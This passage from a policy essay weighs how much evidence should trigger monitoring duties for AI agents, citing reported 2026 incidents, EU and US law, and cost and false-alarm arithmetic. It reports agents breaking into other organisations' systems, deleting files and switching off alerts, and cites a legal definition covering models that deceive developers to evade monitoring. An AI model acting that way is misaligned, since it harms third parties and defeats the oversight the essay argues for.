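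The record also depends on how hard each company has looked for incidents, since a company that doesn't search will find fewer. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That result is useful evidence, but it covers only one kind of incident, and the public has only Anthropic's account of how good the search was.

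OpenAI has begun to publish incidents under its own policy. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is better than learning about them from journalists, but a voluntary scheme lets each company decide what to include. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Without this, a regulator comparing two companies could wrongly judge the more candid one to be more dangerous.

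### Which agents have a demonstrated problem

Whether this record amounts to a demonstrated problem depends on which agents the law would monitor. In *Irving*, the Canadian paper-mill case, the employer had to show a problem in its own workplace. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a workplace, so the law's drafters have to choose the group of agents in which to look for a problem.

The record shows that capable agents can do serious damage, but not that agents in general do so often enough to justify closely monitoring every deployed agent. Most of the severe cases involve models that a few developers were testing, whereas deployed agents include ones that summarise meetings, compare hotel prices and answer customers' questions.

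The evidence is much stronger for OpenAI's models than for other developers' models. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and acknowledged several breaches, which clearly shows a pattern among its models in training and under evaluation. The evidence about its products is mainly the deleted files and GPT-5.6 Sol's small part at Hugging Face, where it ran with reduced safeguards. A law that singled out OpenAI would also punish the company that has disclosed the most and give its competitors a reason to search their records less. Before targeting one developer, a regulator should require the others to search their records to a similar standard.

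It makes more sense to group agents by their permissions, and the relevant group would be agents that can run code, change important data or reach sensitive systems. Agents in this group failed in similar ways in tests and in real work. They got into systems, exposed data, deleted files and switched off alerts. These failures occurred at more than one company. The law should define the group by what an agent can do in practice, since the agents that breached Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access.

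The record probably demonstrates a problem with agents that have these capabilities inside large AI developers. They have failed repeatedly, sometimes during real work, and METR found incidents across the major companies. It is less clear whether a small firm's coding assistant poses the same risk, because it may run on the same model but have tighter limits and no access to anything valuable. A lawmaker would need reports from small firms, or tests of their agents, before treating those agents as equally risky.

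None of the graded cases involved a payment agent that spent a customer's money against instructions. In October, the banks reported attempts to go beyond instructions, but no confirmed loss. Sponsors of the imagined bill on payment agents therefore can't point to a demonstrated problem with those agents. They could argue that payment agents run on the same models as the agents that misbehaved, but they would have to show that the misbehavior persists when an agent has only narrow payment tools. Researchers could test this with invented customers.

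### Evidence that only monitoring would produce

The sponsors might fairly object that demanding evidence first is circular, because nobody has to keep the logs needed to detect misbehaving payment agents. At the Australian inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not told the agency. OpenAI could report the breach only because it had kept records of its test runs.

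Harm caused by AI agents can come to light without a monitoring law when its victims notice it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Users noticed when their files disappeared. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board, and Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm is harder to detect when the victim doesn't notice it or can't tell that an agent was responsible, as when a customer's agent buys an ordinary item from an attacker's shop.

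Monitoring may also shorten the delay in reporting breaches. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours. The Medicare notification took 83 days. But OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 of those days, so better monitoring could have saved at most 54. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's decision about when to disclose the breach, which it made before the political uproar.

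### Acting before harm is documented

One option is to require monitoring based on the danger alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

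*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand too much evidence. The available evidence is biased because familiar, easily measured harms are easier to study and because companies control much of the information. The paper compares such demands to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation by calling for more certainty. The record on agents gives some support to this argument. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

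Evidence also goes out of date. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. A good safety record for agents that mostly looked things up would be little evidence that agents that mostly act are safe. If lawmakers wait for several years of data, it may describe systems that are no longer in use.

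Those harmed by waiting often had no say in it. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company can accept a risk to its own business, but that is a poor reason to let it impose the same risk on others.

These arguments make a persuasive case for acting, but they are less helpful in choosing a measure. A frightening danger could support event logs, content logs or a ban. The breach of Hugging Face also weakens the case for collecting more data alone, since OpenAI had two warnings and carried on. A law that required companies to record everything, but made no one responsible for responding to alerts, might have changed nothing.

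### Requiring a record first

The opposite answer is to require documented harm in the group before imposing a general measure. Its supporters can point out that victims, researchers, companies and journalists provided a great deal of evidence in 2026. Legislators and investigators can also gather evidence without requiring every payment company to store its customers' conversations. Legislators can summon executives, as the Australian parliament did, or fund tests on artificial data. Investigators can compel particular companies to hand over documents, and Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI.

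Waiting can also produce a better law. A legislature that acted at the start of 2026 might well have focused on shopping agents and bad purchases. In the most serious cases that followed, developers' own agents broke into other organisations' systems, and content logs of hotel bookings would not have helped. Once companies had spent money on the wrong monitoring system, they and the firms selling it would have had reasons to keep it. Advocates of early action sometimes give this side of the evidence dilemma too little attention.

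Requiring proof also protects customers. Monitoring a million people's purchases is certain to intrude on their privacy now, while the benefit is uncertain and would come later. Customers can see their own bank statements, so if the sponsors cannot find even a few hundred cases of overspending, that is some evidence that overspending is rare.

This last argument works for overspending because customers can notice it. It fails for hidden manipulation, and it is weak when victims can't connect the harm to an agent. Much of the 2026 evidence also depended on companies choosing to search their files and publish what they found. A strict requirement of proof would reward them for stopping, because a company with serious problems could withhold the evidence that would justify regulating it.

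### Starting with light data collection

A legislature can avoid both problems by first requiring only the data it needs to decide whether to go further. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should rest on evidence and also help produce it faster. Its proposals include better monitoring for harm after release, more transparency from companies and legal protection for outside researchers.

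Casper and colleagues criticize evidence-based policy but reach a similar position. They think that requiring developers to document and report their activities needs less prior evidence than restricting those activities. Their list of 15 policy goals includes incident reporting and reports on monitoring after release. The two groups therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and mostly about how much a government should do while the evidence is still coming in.

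For payment agents, a first stage might require companies to keep event logs and report a few totals: how many purchases their agents made, how many customers disputed, and how many disputes the company upheld. All companies would use the same definitions and count near misses separately. If they reported 40 million purchases and 6,000 upheld disputes, a regulator could compare that rate, 1.5 per 10,000, with the rate for similar purchases that people make themselves. If the agents' rate were ten times higher, the sponsors could point to a demonstrated problem, but if the rates were about equal, they would need a different argument for content logs.

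This approach is easier to defend as proportionate because the weaker evidence supports a milder intrusion. It also sensibly puts the burden on the companies, which hold the records and can count purchases cheaply. Searching for incidents afterwards can cost far more, as OpenAI's bill shows, although its search covers much more than event data.

Even a light measure can go wrong. Event logs reveal more about customers than their name suggests, and a legislature might keep extending a temporary scheme without reviewing the results. The logs would also miss many purchases caused by hidden instructions, so a low dispute rate could be falsely reassuring. The first stage should therefore include tests with planted instructions. The law should specify in advance which results would justify content logs and which would end the scheme. Otherwise supporters could take a high dispute rate as proof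 of danger but dismiss a low one on the grounds that the logs recorded too little.

Light collection would also be too slow for agents that can already break into other organisations' systems. For such agents inside large AI developers, the existing record supports real-time review now, by named people authorised to stop a run. The case for starting with light collection is strongest where the danger is moderate and there is almost no record of problems, as with payment agents.

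## What triggers monitoring duties in current AI law

AI laws already impose monitoring duties, most of which do not depend on any record of harm. Four things can trigger a duty: a listed use of the system, such as deciding who gets a loan; a model or developer above a certain size; an incident; or an official's suspicion of a particular company or model. Listed uses and size thresholds lead to general measures, while suspicion leads to targeted ones. After an incident, a company usually has to report what happened, and the report may give a regulator grounds to look further.

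### Listed uses in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, monitoring duties depend mainly on what a system is used for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that decides loan applications therefore counts as high-risk even if no such agent has ever made a serious mistake.

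Four articles then require logging or monitoring. They divide the work between the deployer and the provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market:

- Article 12: the system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life.
- Article 19: the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26: the deployer must do the same with the logs it controls, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.
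- Article 72: the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

None of the four mentions a prior incident. Article 12 is also vague about what to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its release and detecting substantial changes to it. The article gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Because the input is content, the Act's most specific requirement to log content applies to one of the uses that intrude most on privacy.

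*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. It says many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, which these logs do not capture. If that reading is right, the Act requires a fuller record than many companies expect. The reading is open to dispute, however, because Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

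The EU AI Act has no high-risk category specifically for agents. An agent that books hotels probably falls outside Annex III, which does not list shopping as a high-risk use. The hypothetical bill on payment agents would therefore add a duty that EU law does not impose.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

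The legislators explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. They did not claim that high-risk systems had proved safer than expected. They also could not have considered the summer's incidents, since the text dates from 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its platform. The sponsors of any logging bill therefore need to show both that there is a danger and that companies will know how to comply by the date in the bill.

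The rules that define a high-risk system are postponed until December 2027, so Article 72 appears to cover nothing before then, even though it was not itself postponed. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template so that providers could tailor their plans.

Systems put into service before the new date may stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk duties apply to them only once their design changes significantly. One unit in service is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A lender could start using a loan agent in November 2027 and run thousands of copies without the logging duty, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Most agents change too often for the exemption to last, but it gives companies a reason to put off a major redesign,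 even one that would make the agent safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Where the AI Act asks for evidence

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new vote on the whole Act. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria. One is how far the use has already caused harm or significant concern, as shown, for example, by "reports or documented allegations". Others include how autonomously the system acts, how many people it could harm and whether anyone can reverse the result.

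This threshold is fairly low, because unproven allegations count and a use with no recorded harm could still qualify on the other criteria. The limit on areas is stricter. If shopping falls outside all eight areas, the Commission could not add payment agents even if they had emptied 10,000 accounts, and Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established "a causal link" between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, and less if someone has died or critical infrastructure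 is affected. The provider does not need to be certain of the link, but the harm must have happened, so near misses do not have to be reported.

Articles 90 and 92 come closest to a rule triggered by suspicion. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie most agents. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it "has reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give facts and reasons. The AI Office may then evaluate the model to investigate the risk, and the Commission may demand access to it, including its source code.

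Article 92 allows such an investigation "in particular following" an alert, so the AI Office can start one for other reasons. It may also evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. However, evaluations test the model and do not oblige anyone to monitor agents while they work for customers.

These powers have applied since August 2026, so the EU can already act on suspicion, but the logging duties do not yet apply. This order is awkward because forming a suspicion requires ordinary records. For now, the panel has to rely largely on published incidents, outside research and what developers choose to disclose.

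### New powers for the AI Office

The amendment also gave the AI Office powers over some finished systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These powers would cover an agent OpenAI built on its own model, but generally not one a travel site built on the same model. The AI Office may open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". This resembles the German rule on covert monitoring of employees, except that the AI Office can act on suspicion of any breach of the Act, even one that poses no danger.

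The wording is less consistent on when a national regulator can ask the AI Office to look into a company. A paragraph added to Article 75 requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach, while the new Article 75a allows a request when the regulator "has reason to suspect" one. The stricter version also requires a description of the facts, so a careful regulator would meet it. The European Parliament and Council do not explain the difference, which a company could cite when contesting a request.

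The most important power for monitoring has no express evidence threshold. The AI Office may order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for checking its compliance, which could include customers' conversations with an agent. The article does not require suspicion, set a maximum period or mention customers. General EU law would require the order to be proportionate, and the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. Still, it is odd that the AI Office needs reasonable grounds to open an investigation but not to order a company to keep customers' data.

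### Size and incidents in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks from internal use of their models. A company can hardly make these assessments honestly without monitoring its internal agents, but the law does not specify what to log.

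Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition covers deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

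The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, and its cost was presumably far below $1 billion. The breach could qualify only as deception, and lawyers could dispute what the evaluation was designed to elicit. The year's best-documented agent failure might therefore not have been reportable even in the state where OpenAI is based. The Medicare breach, which the Australian agency rated as low impact, almost certainly would not have been reportable there.

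Even if it had been, the deadline would have shortened only the 29 days that OpenAI waited after documenting the breach, because the limit runs from when the company finds out. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 of those days, and a three-day limit would have saved 26.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois' SB 315 combines a size threshold with incident reports and audits. An audit could find a weakness that incident reports miss, since an auditor can ask why staff let a test continue after an alert. California has also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

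SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on whoever trained the underlying model, so they do not require a payment company to monitor or log its agents. The model's developer may know little about what the payment company's customers asked for. The two laws are a better fit for large developers' internal agents, for which the evidence of a problem is also strongest.

### Liability in the Hawley–Murphy bill

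On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright noted that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would apply the main US anti-hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Existing hacking law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright notes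 that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

The reported provisions do not require monitoring. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's theory that developers would take more care if they expected to pay for the damage. That care would presumably include some monitoring. A court might also treat monitoring as one of the "reasonable safeguards".

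But liability could also discourage record-keeping. If a developer's logs record its agent trying to break into a website in May, a prosecutor can use them to prove what the developer knew in June. A company that keeps no logs avoids creating this evidence. The words "had reason to know" reduce that advantage, since a prosecutor could instead use test results or published incidents involving similar models, but they don't remove it, particularly for a small operator that can plausibly claim never to have heard of the danger. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep at least event logs.

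Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose new terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. That gives the customer a strong reason to monitor its agent, but the developer may hold the records the customer would need. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that pays 900 francs for a room when the limit was 700.

### Other proposals in Congress

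Senator Warner's bill comes closer to the imagined one. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) covers the June draft, which would require consumer agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The type of agent triggers this duty, even if the company has had no incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill in July, citing the Hugging Face attack, on the day OpenAI revealed its agents' part in it. The attack is weak evidence for this duty because those agents were not consumer agents. Recording actions is event logging, which is milder than the content logging in the imagined bill and so needs less evidence.

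Another Senate bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to make AI suppliers report security incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that it would cover companies with at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI if they, or the developers of the models they use, had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report "known or suspected" security incidents affecting their models, and would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. Because suspected incidents count, a company could not wait to finish its investigation before reporting.

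Anthropic has circulated its own draft law, which would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an interest in making its products hard to block, but the draft's structure follows Alexy's second law sensibly, because a developer must accept testing based on its models' power alone, while the government needs strong evidence to stop a release.

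At a Senate hearing on 30 September, several lawmakers supported more public reporting of incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told them that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI to monitor AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A law requiring a person to watch every agent would therefore be impractical, however strong the evidence for it.

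### How strict the trigger words are

| Provision | Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | A listed use | No | Logging |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of listed uses | No, but it counts | A new use joins the list |
| AI Act, Article 90 | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | No | Alert, then possibly an evaluation |
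| AI Office investigations | "Reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" | No | Investigation |
| AI Office retention orders | None stated beyond necessity | No | A company must keep its data |
| AI Act, Article 73 | "Reasonable likelihood" of a causal link | Yes | Report |
| SB 53 incident reports | A critical safety incident | Usually | Report |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, developers | "Knew, or had reason to know" of hacking capabilities | Usually | Liability |
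| Anthropic's draft | "Imminent risk" of mass harm, and a judge's approval | No | The government may block a model |

These phrases differ both in how certain someone must be and in what they must be certain of. The scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect", but it must suspect a concrete risk on the scale of the whole EU. Even conclusive proof that an agent had botched a thousand hotel bookings would not qualify. The AI Office needs somewhat firmer grounds for an investigation, but a breach of a minor transparency rule could supply them. Drafters have to set both requirements, and a demanding choice on one can make up for a lenient choice on the other.

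More intrusive duties also do not consistently require more proof. Reporting is a light burden, yet Article 73 and most of SB 53 require it only after actual harm. Ordering a company to retain its users' data is much more intrusive but requires no stated suspicion. If the required proof rose with intrusiveness, near misses would trigger reports, and retention orders would require at least reasonable grounds.

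### The case for triggers based on category

A company can usually tell in advance whether it offers credit or has revenue above $500 million, so it can build logging into its agent from the start, which is cheaper than adding it after a regulator becomes suspicious. When the trigger is "reason to suspect" a problem, lawyers argue afterwards about whether it was met.

Category triggers also apply before anyone is hurt, which matters most where the first failure could be serious or where victims would never learn that an agent had harmed them. A person whom a loan agent wrongly rejects sees only a refusal, so complaints may never reveal a pattern that can be found in the agent's logs.

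There is a fairness argument as well. Unlike a trigger that depends on known incidents, a category treats OpenAI and a secretive competitor alike.

### The case against

Categories impose duties on systems that have caused no harm and may be unlikely to. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council accepted part of this criticism. They found that the definition of a "safety component" risked making systems high-risk "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach", and narrowed it to exclude, for example, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance. Article 6 similarly lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. These exceptions help, but the provider makes the initial judgement and has an interest in finding its own system exempt.

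The more serious problem is that the AI Act's high-risk categories can miss agents, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. A general agent may have no fixed purpose, and users can give it work the provider never planned for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not doing a listed high-risk task. Annex III covers a simple program that ranks job applicants but may not cover a payment agent with access to someone's savings.

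Size thresholds have a similar gap. A small company can give a modest model access to a hospital's database, and neither the company's revenue nor the computation used to train the model will reflect the danger. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, more of these models will fall below a fixed limit such as 10²⁶ operations.

Legislatures also tend to add categories to these lists only after harm has occurred. In 2026, two years after the original Act, the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, citing the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, and many people had already become victims by then. Legislatures that use category rules therefore still have to wait for evidence, because someone has to notice that the list is incomplete.

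Grouping agents by their permissions would close some of these gaps. A company can check its agent's permissions about as easily as its own revenue, and permissions are more closely related than revenue to the harm the agent could cause. The grouping would still cover many agents that never misbehave. That is acceptable if the company must keep an event log with strict limits on access, but much harder to defend if it must keep a content log.

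## Calculating and revising a threshold

Besides using categories, a legislature could calculate how often things must go wrong before monitoring is worth its cost. The arithmetic is simple, but few of the necessary figures exist for AI agents, so the examples below use invented ones.

### When monitoring pays for itself

Suppose payment agents cause serious losses, such as emptied savings accounts, at a rate of *r* per task, where a task is one instruction from a customer. If the average loss does *H* dollars of harm, agents cause *r × H* dollars of harm per task. Monitoring that prevents a share *e* of this harm saves *r × e × H*. If monitoring costs *C* per task, including the cost to privacy, it pays when *r × e × H* is greater than *C*, or:

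r > C ÷ (e × H)

Suppose content logs cost $0.02 per task and prevent 40% of the harm, and the average serious loss is $50,000. The threshold is then 0.02 ÷ (0.4 × 50,000), or one serious loss per million tasks. If agents caused two per million, the logs would save $0.04 per task and cost $0.02.

Sponsors could easily overestimate *e*. If companies stored the logs but rarely opened them, the logs might prevent only 2% of the harm, and the threshold would rise to 20 losses per million.

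The calculation so far compares content logs with no monitoring at all. The sponsors should also compare content logs with milder measures, as the necessity step of a proportionality test requires. The table adds invented figures for event logs and automated review.

| Measure | Cost per task | Harm prevented | Pays compared with no monitoring | Pays compared with the measure above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
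| Event logs | $0.002 | 20% | Above 0.2 losses per million | – |
| Automated review | $0.007 | 30% | Above 0.5 per million | Above 1 per million |
| Content logs | $0.02 | 40% | Above 1 per million | Above 2.6 per million |

The last column shows the extra cost of each measure divided by the extra harm it prevents. Content logs cost $0.013 more than automated review and prevent another 10% of the harm, so the threshold is 0.013 ÷ (0.1 × 50,000), or 2.6 losses per million. If agents caused 1.5 losses per million, the sponsors could truthfully say that content logs were worth their cost, but automated review would be the better choice.

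### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company reports that its agent has completed a million tasks without a serious loss. An agent that causes an average of one serious loss per million tasks would still have about a 37% chance of matching that record, so the report is only weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* tries, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. The rule uses 3 because when about three events are expected, the chance of seeing none is 5%. To show a rate below one per million, the company therefore needs about 3 million tasks without a loss. If half of all losses go unnoticed, it needs about 6 million tasks without a noticed loss, because at the threshold rate it would notice only one loss per 2 million tasks.

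A company whose agent completes 100,000 tasks a day would reach 3 million tasks in a month. A start-up whose agent completes 1,000 a day would need more than eight years, and would have replaced its agent many times by then. Pooling the records of companies that use the same model and similar tools would help small firms, though a fault in one firm's setup could go unnoticed in the combined records.

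The rule also assumes that tasks are independent, but an AI agent's tasks often aren't. If an attacker discovers a new hidden instruction in June, millions of clean tasks in May are weak evidence of what will happen next. The 3 million tasks should therefore be spread over time and different kinds of purchase.

Proving that the rate is too high can take much less data. If the true rate were one per million, the chance of any loss in an agent's first 50,000 tasks would be about 5%, so a loss that early is fairly strong evidence that the rate is higher. But a regulator watching 20 companies, each with 50,000 tasks, would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one loss even if every agent were exactly at the threshold. The regulator would be wrong to pick out the company with the loss afterwards and treat it as a 5% coincidence.

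### The record at the paper mill

These calculations also help explain the dispute in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Communications, Energy and Paperworkers Union of Canada, Local 30 v. Irving* (2013). The court upheld an arbitration board's decision against random alcohol tests at a paper mill. The mill had recorded eight incidents of drinking or impairment in 15 years, but no alcohol-related accident, injury or near miss.

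Eight incidents in 15 years is about one every two years, but the formula uses the rate of serious accidents. If one incident in 100 leads to such an accident, the mill could expect one accident in roughly 190 years. If it had recorded only a tenth of the incidents, it could expect one in 19 years, which is much more worrying at a dangerous workplace. The dissenting judges thought the board was wrong to demand a link between alcohol use and accidents, because an employer need not wait until someone is hurt. Their objection has merit, since incidents can be evidence of danger before any accident. But someone still has to estimate how often incidents lead to accidents and how many go unrecorded.

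The mill's 15 years without an alcohol-related accident don't show that the risk was low. By the rule of three, they exclude only rates above 3 in 15 years, so the mill might still have faced one such accident every five years on average.

The test results prove even less. Nobody tested positive in the policy's first 22 months. The mill was to test 10% of employees in safety-critical jobs each year, which would be about 55 random tests over that period if there were 300 such employees. Fifty-five clean tests are consistent with up to 5.5% of these employees being over the limit at any given time. Testing may also have produced some of the clean results by deterring people from drinking.

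A survey can sometimes find problems that random tests miss. In an earlier case cited in *Irving*, an arbitrator upheld random alcohol tests at an oil refinery after 2.7% of employees in one group reported a near miss due to alcohol or drugs in the past year. If each of those employees had been impaired on one shift in 200, a random test would have had about a 1 in 7,400 chance of catching someone. Ruling out a problem of that size would take about 22,000 negative tests. For payment agents, a survey of customers might find losses that never became formal complaints.

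When the data are this thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The employer could not show that the mill had a serious alcohol problem, and the union could hardly have proved that it didn't. So who had to supply the evidence probably mattered more than whether the employer had to show a serious alcohol problem or just some problem, a point on which the judges disagreed.

### False alarms

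Rare events are also hard to monitor. Suppose a program catches 80% of serious losses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary tasks. If one task in a million involves a serious loss, the program raises an average of 0.8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million tasks, or about 1,250 false alarms for every true one.

For a company with 100,000 tasks a day, that means 100 false alarms a day and a true one every 12 or 13 days. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each alarm, the false alarms cost $3,125 per true alarm. This may be a reasonable price for a chance to prevent a $50,000 loss. But for each true alarm, a stranger also looks at 1,250 innocent customers' purchases. And reviewers who have dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row may dismiss a true one too, so a program that catches 80% of losses could prevent much less than 80% of the harm.

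A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers see. If it forwards 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 14 false alarms for every true one, and the system would catch 72% of losses instead of 80%. This works only if the two checks make different errors. If both flag a large gift to a relative as theft, the second check removes few of the false alarms.

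Monitoring a riskier group also helps. If one task in 10,000 involved a serious loss, the original program would raise only 12 or 13 false alarms for every true one. This supports concentrating close monitoring on agents with access to savings accounts, since a program that is useful there could be nearly useless for hotel bookings.

### What the calculation leaves out

A single cost figure can hide a large disagreement about privacy. Suppose one cent of the two-cent cost of content logs pays for computing and staff, and the other represents lost privacy. Someone who values the lost privacy at 20 cents would put the total cost at 21 cents and the threshold at more than ten losses per million. Surveys could ask customers what they would pay to avoid the logs, but people might give a much lower figure than if asked what payment they would accept to allow them. Alexy's formula grades the intrusion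 instead of assigning it a dollar amount. It is better for sponsors to publish the threshold for several privacy values than to hide one value inside *C*.

The harm per loss, *H*, causes a different problem because a rare catastrophe can dominate the average. Suppose 999 losses in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the last costs $49 million. The average is about $50,000, and 98% of it comes from that one loss. At one loss per million tasks, a regulator would expect to see such a loss once in a billion tasks, so *H* depends almost entirely on a guess. If the guess is ten times too high, the true average is about $5,900 and the threshold rises from one to 8.5 losses per million tasks.

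The calculation becomes nearly useless for larger hypothetical disasters. If the harm were $1 billion, content logs would justify their cost at a rate of one event per 20 billion tasks, and it would take 60 billion tasks without an event to show that the rate was lower. Almost any measure could be justified this way. Sponsors who cite a possible catastrophe should have to show how an agent could cause it, preferably in a test, and how the logs would stop it. Content logs that catch 40% of ordinary overspending might not stop an attack that empties every account in ten minutes.

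The sum also doesn't show how the benefits and losses are distributed. If banks refund stolen money, they get most of the savings from the logs, while customers and the people named in their messages lose privacy. A legislature could make the companies that save money pay for safeguards, or let customers refuse content logs if they accept a low spending limit. A positive total is a reason to consider a measure, but it doesn't establish that the measure is fair or lawful.

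### Testing rates that follow the evidence

US transport rules show how a threshold can move as evidence changes. Trucking companies must give random, unannounced drug tests to drivers who need a commercial licence. Each year, the number of tests must equal at least a set percentage of driver positions. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) adjusts this percentage under 49 CFR 382.305.

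The text published by FindLaw, a legal information site, links the testing rate to the share of random tests that are positive across the industry. If companies are testing at 25% and the positive rate reaches 1.0% in any year, the head of the FMCSA must raise the testing rate to 50%. After two consecutive years below 1.0%, the head may lower it again. In 1994, the US Department of Transportation (DOT) cited safety concerns to explain a similar rule for alcohol tests, which required two years of data to lower the testing rate but only one to raise it.

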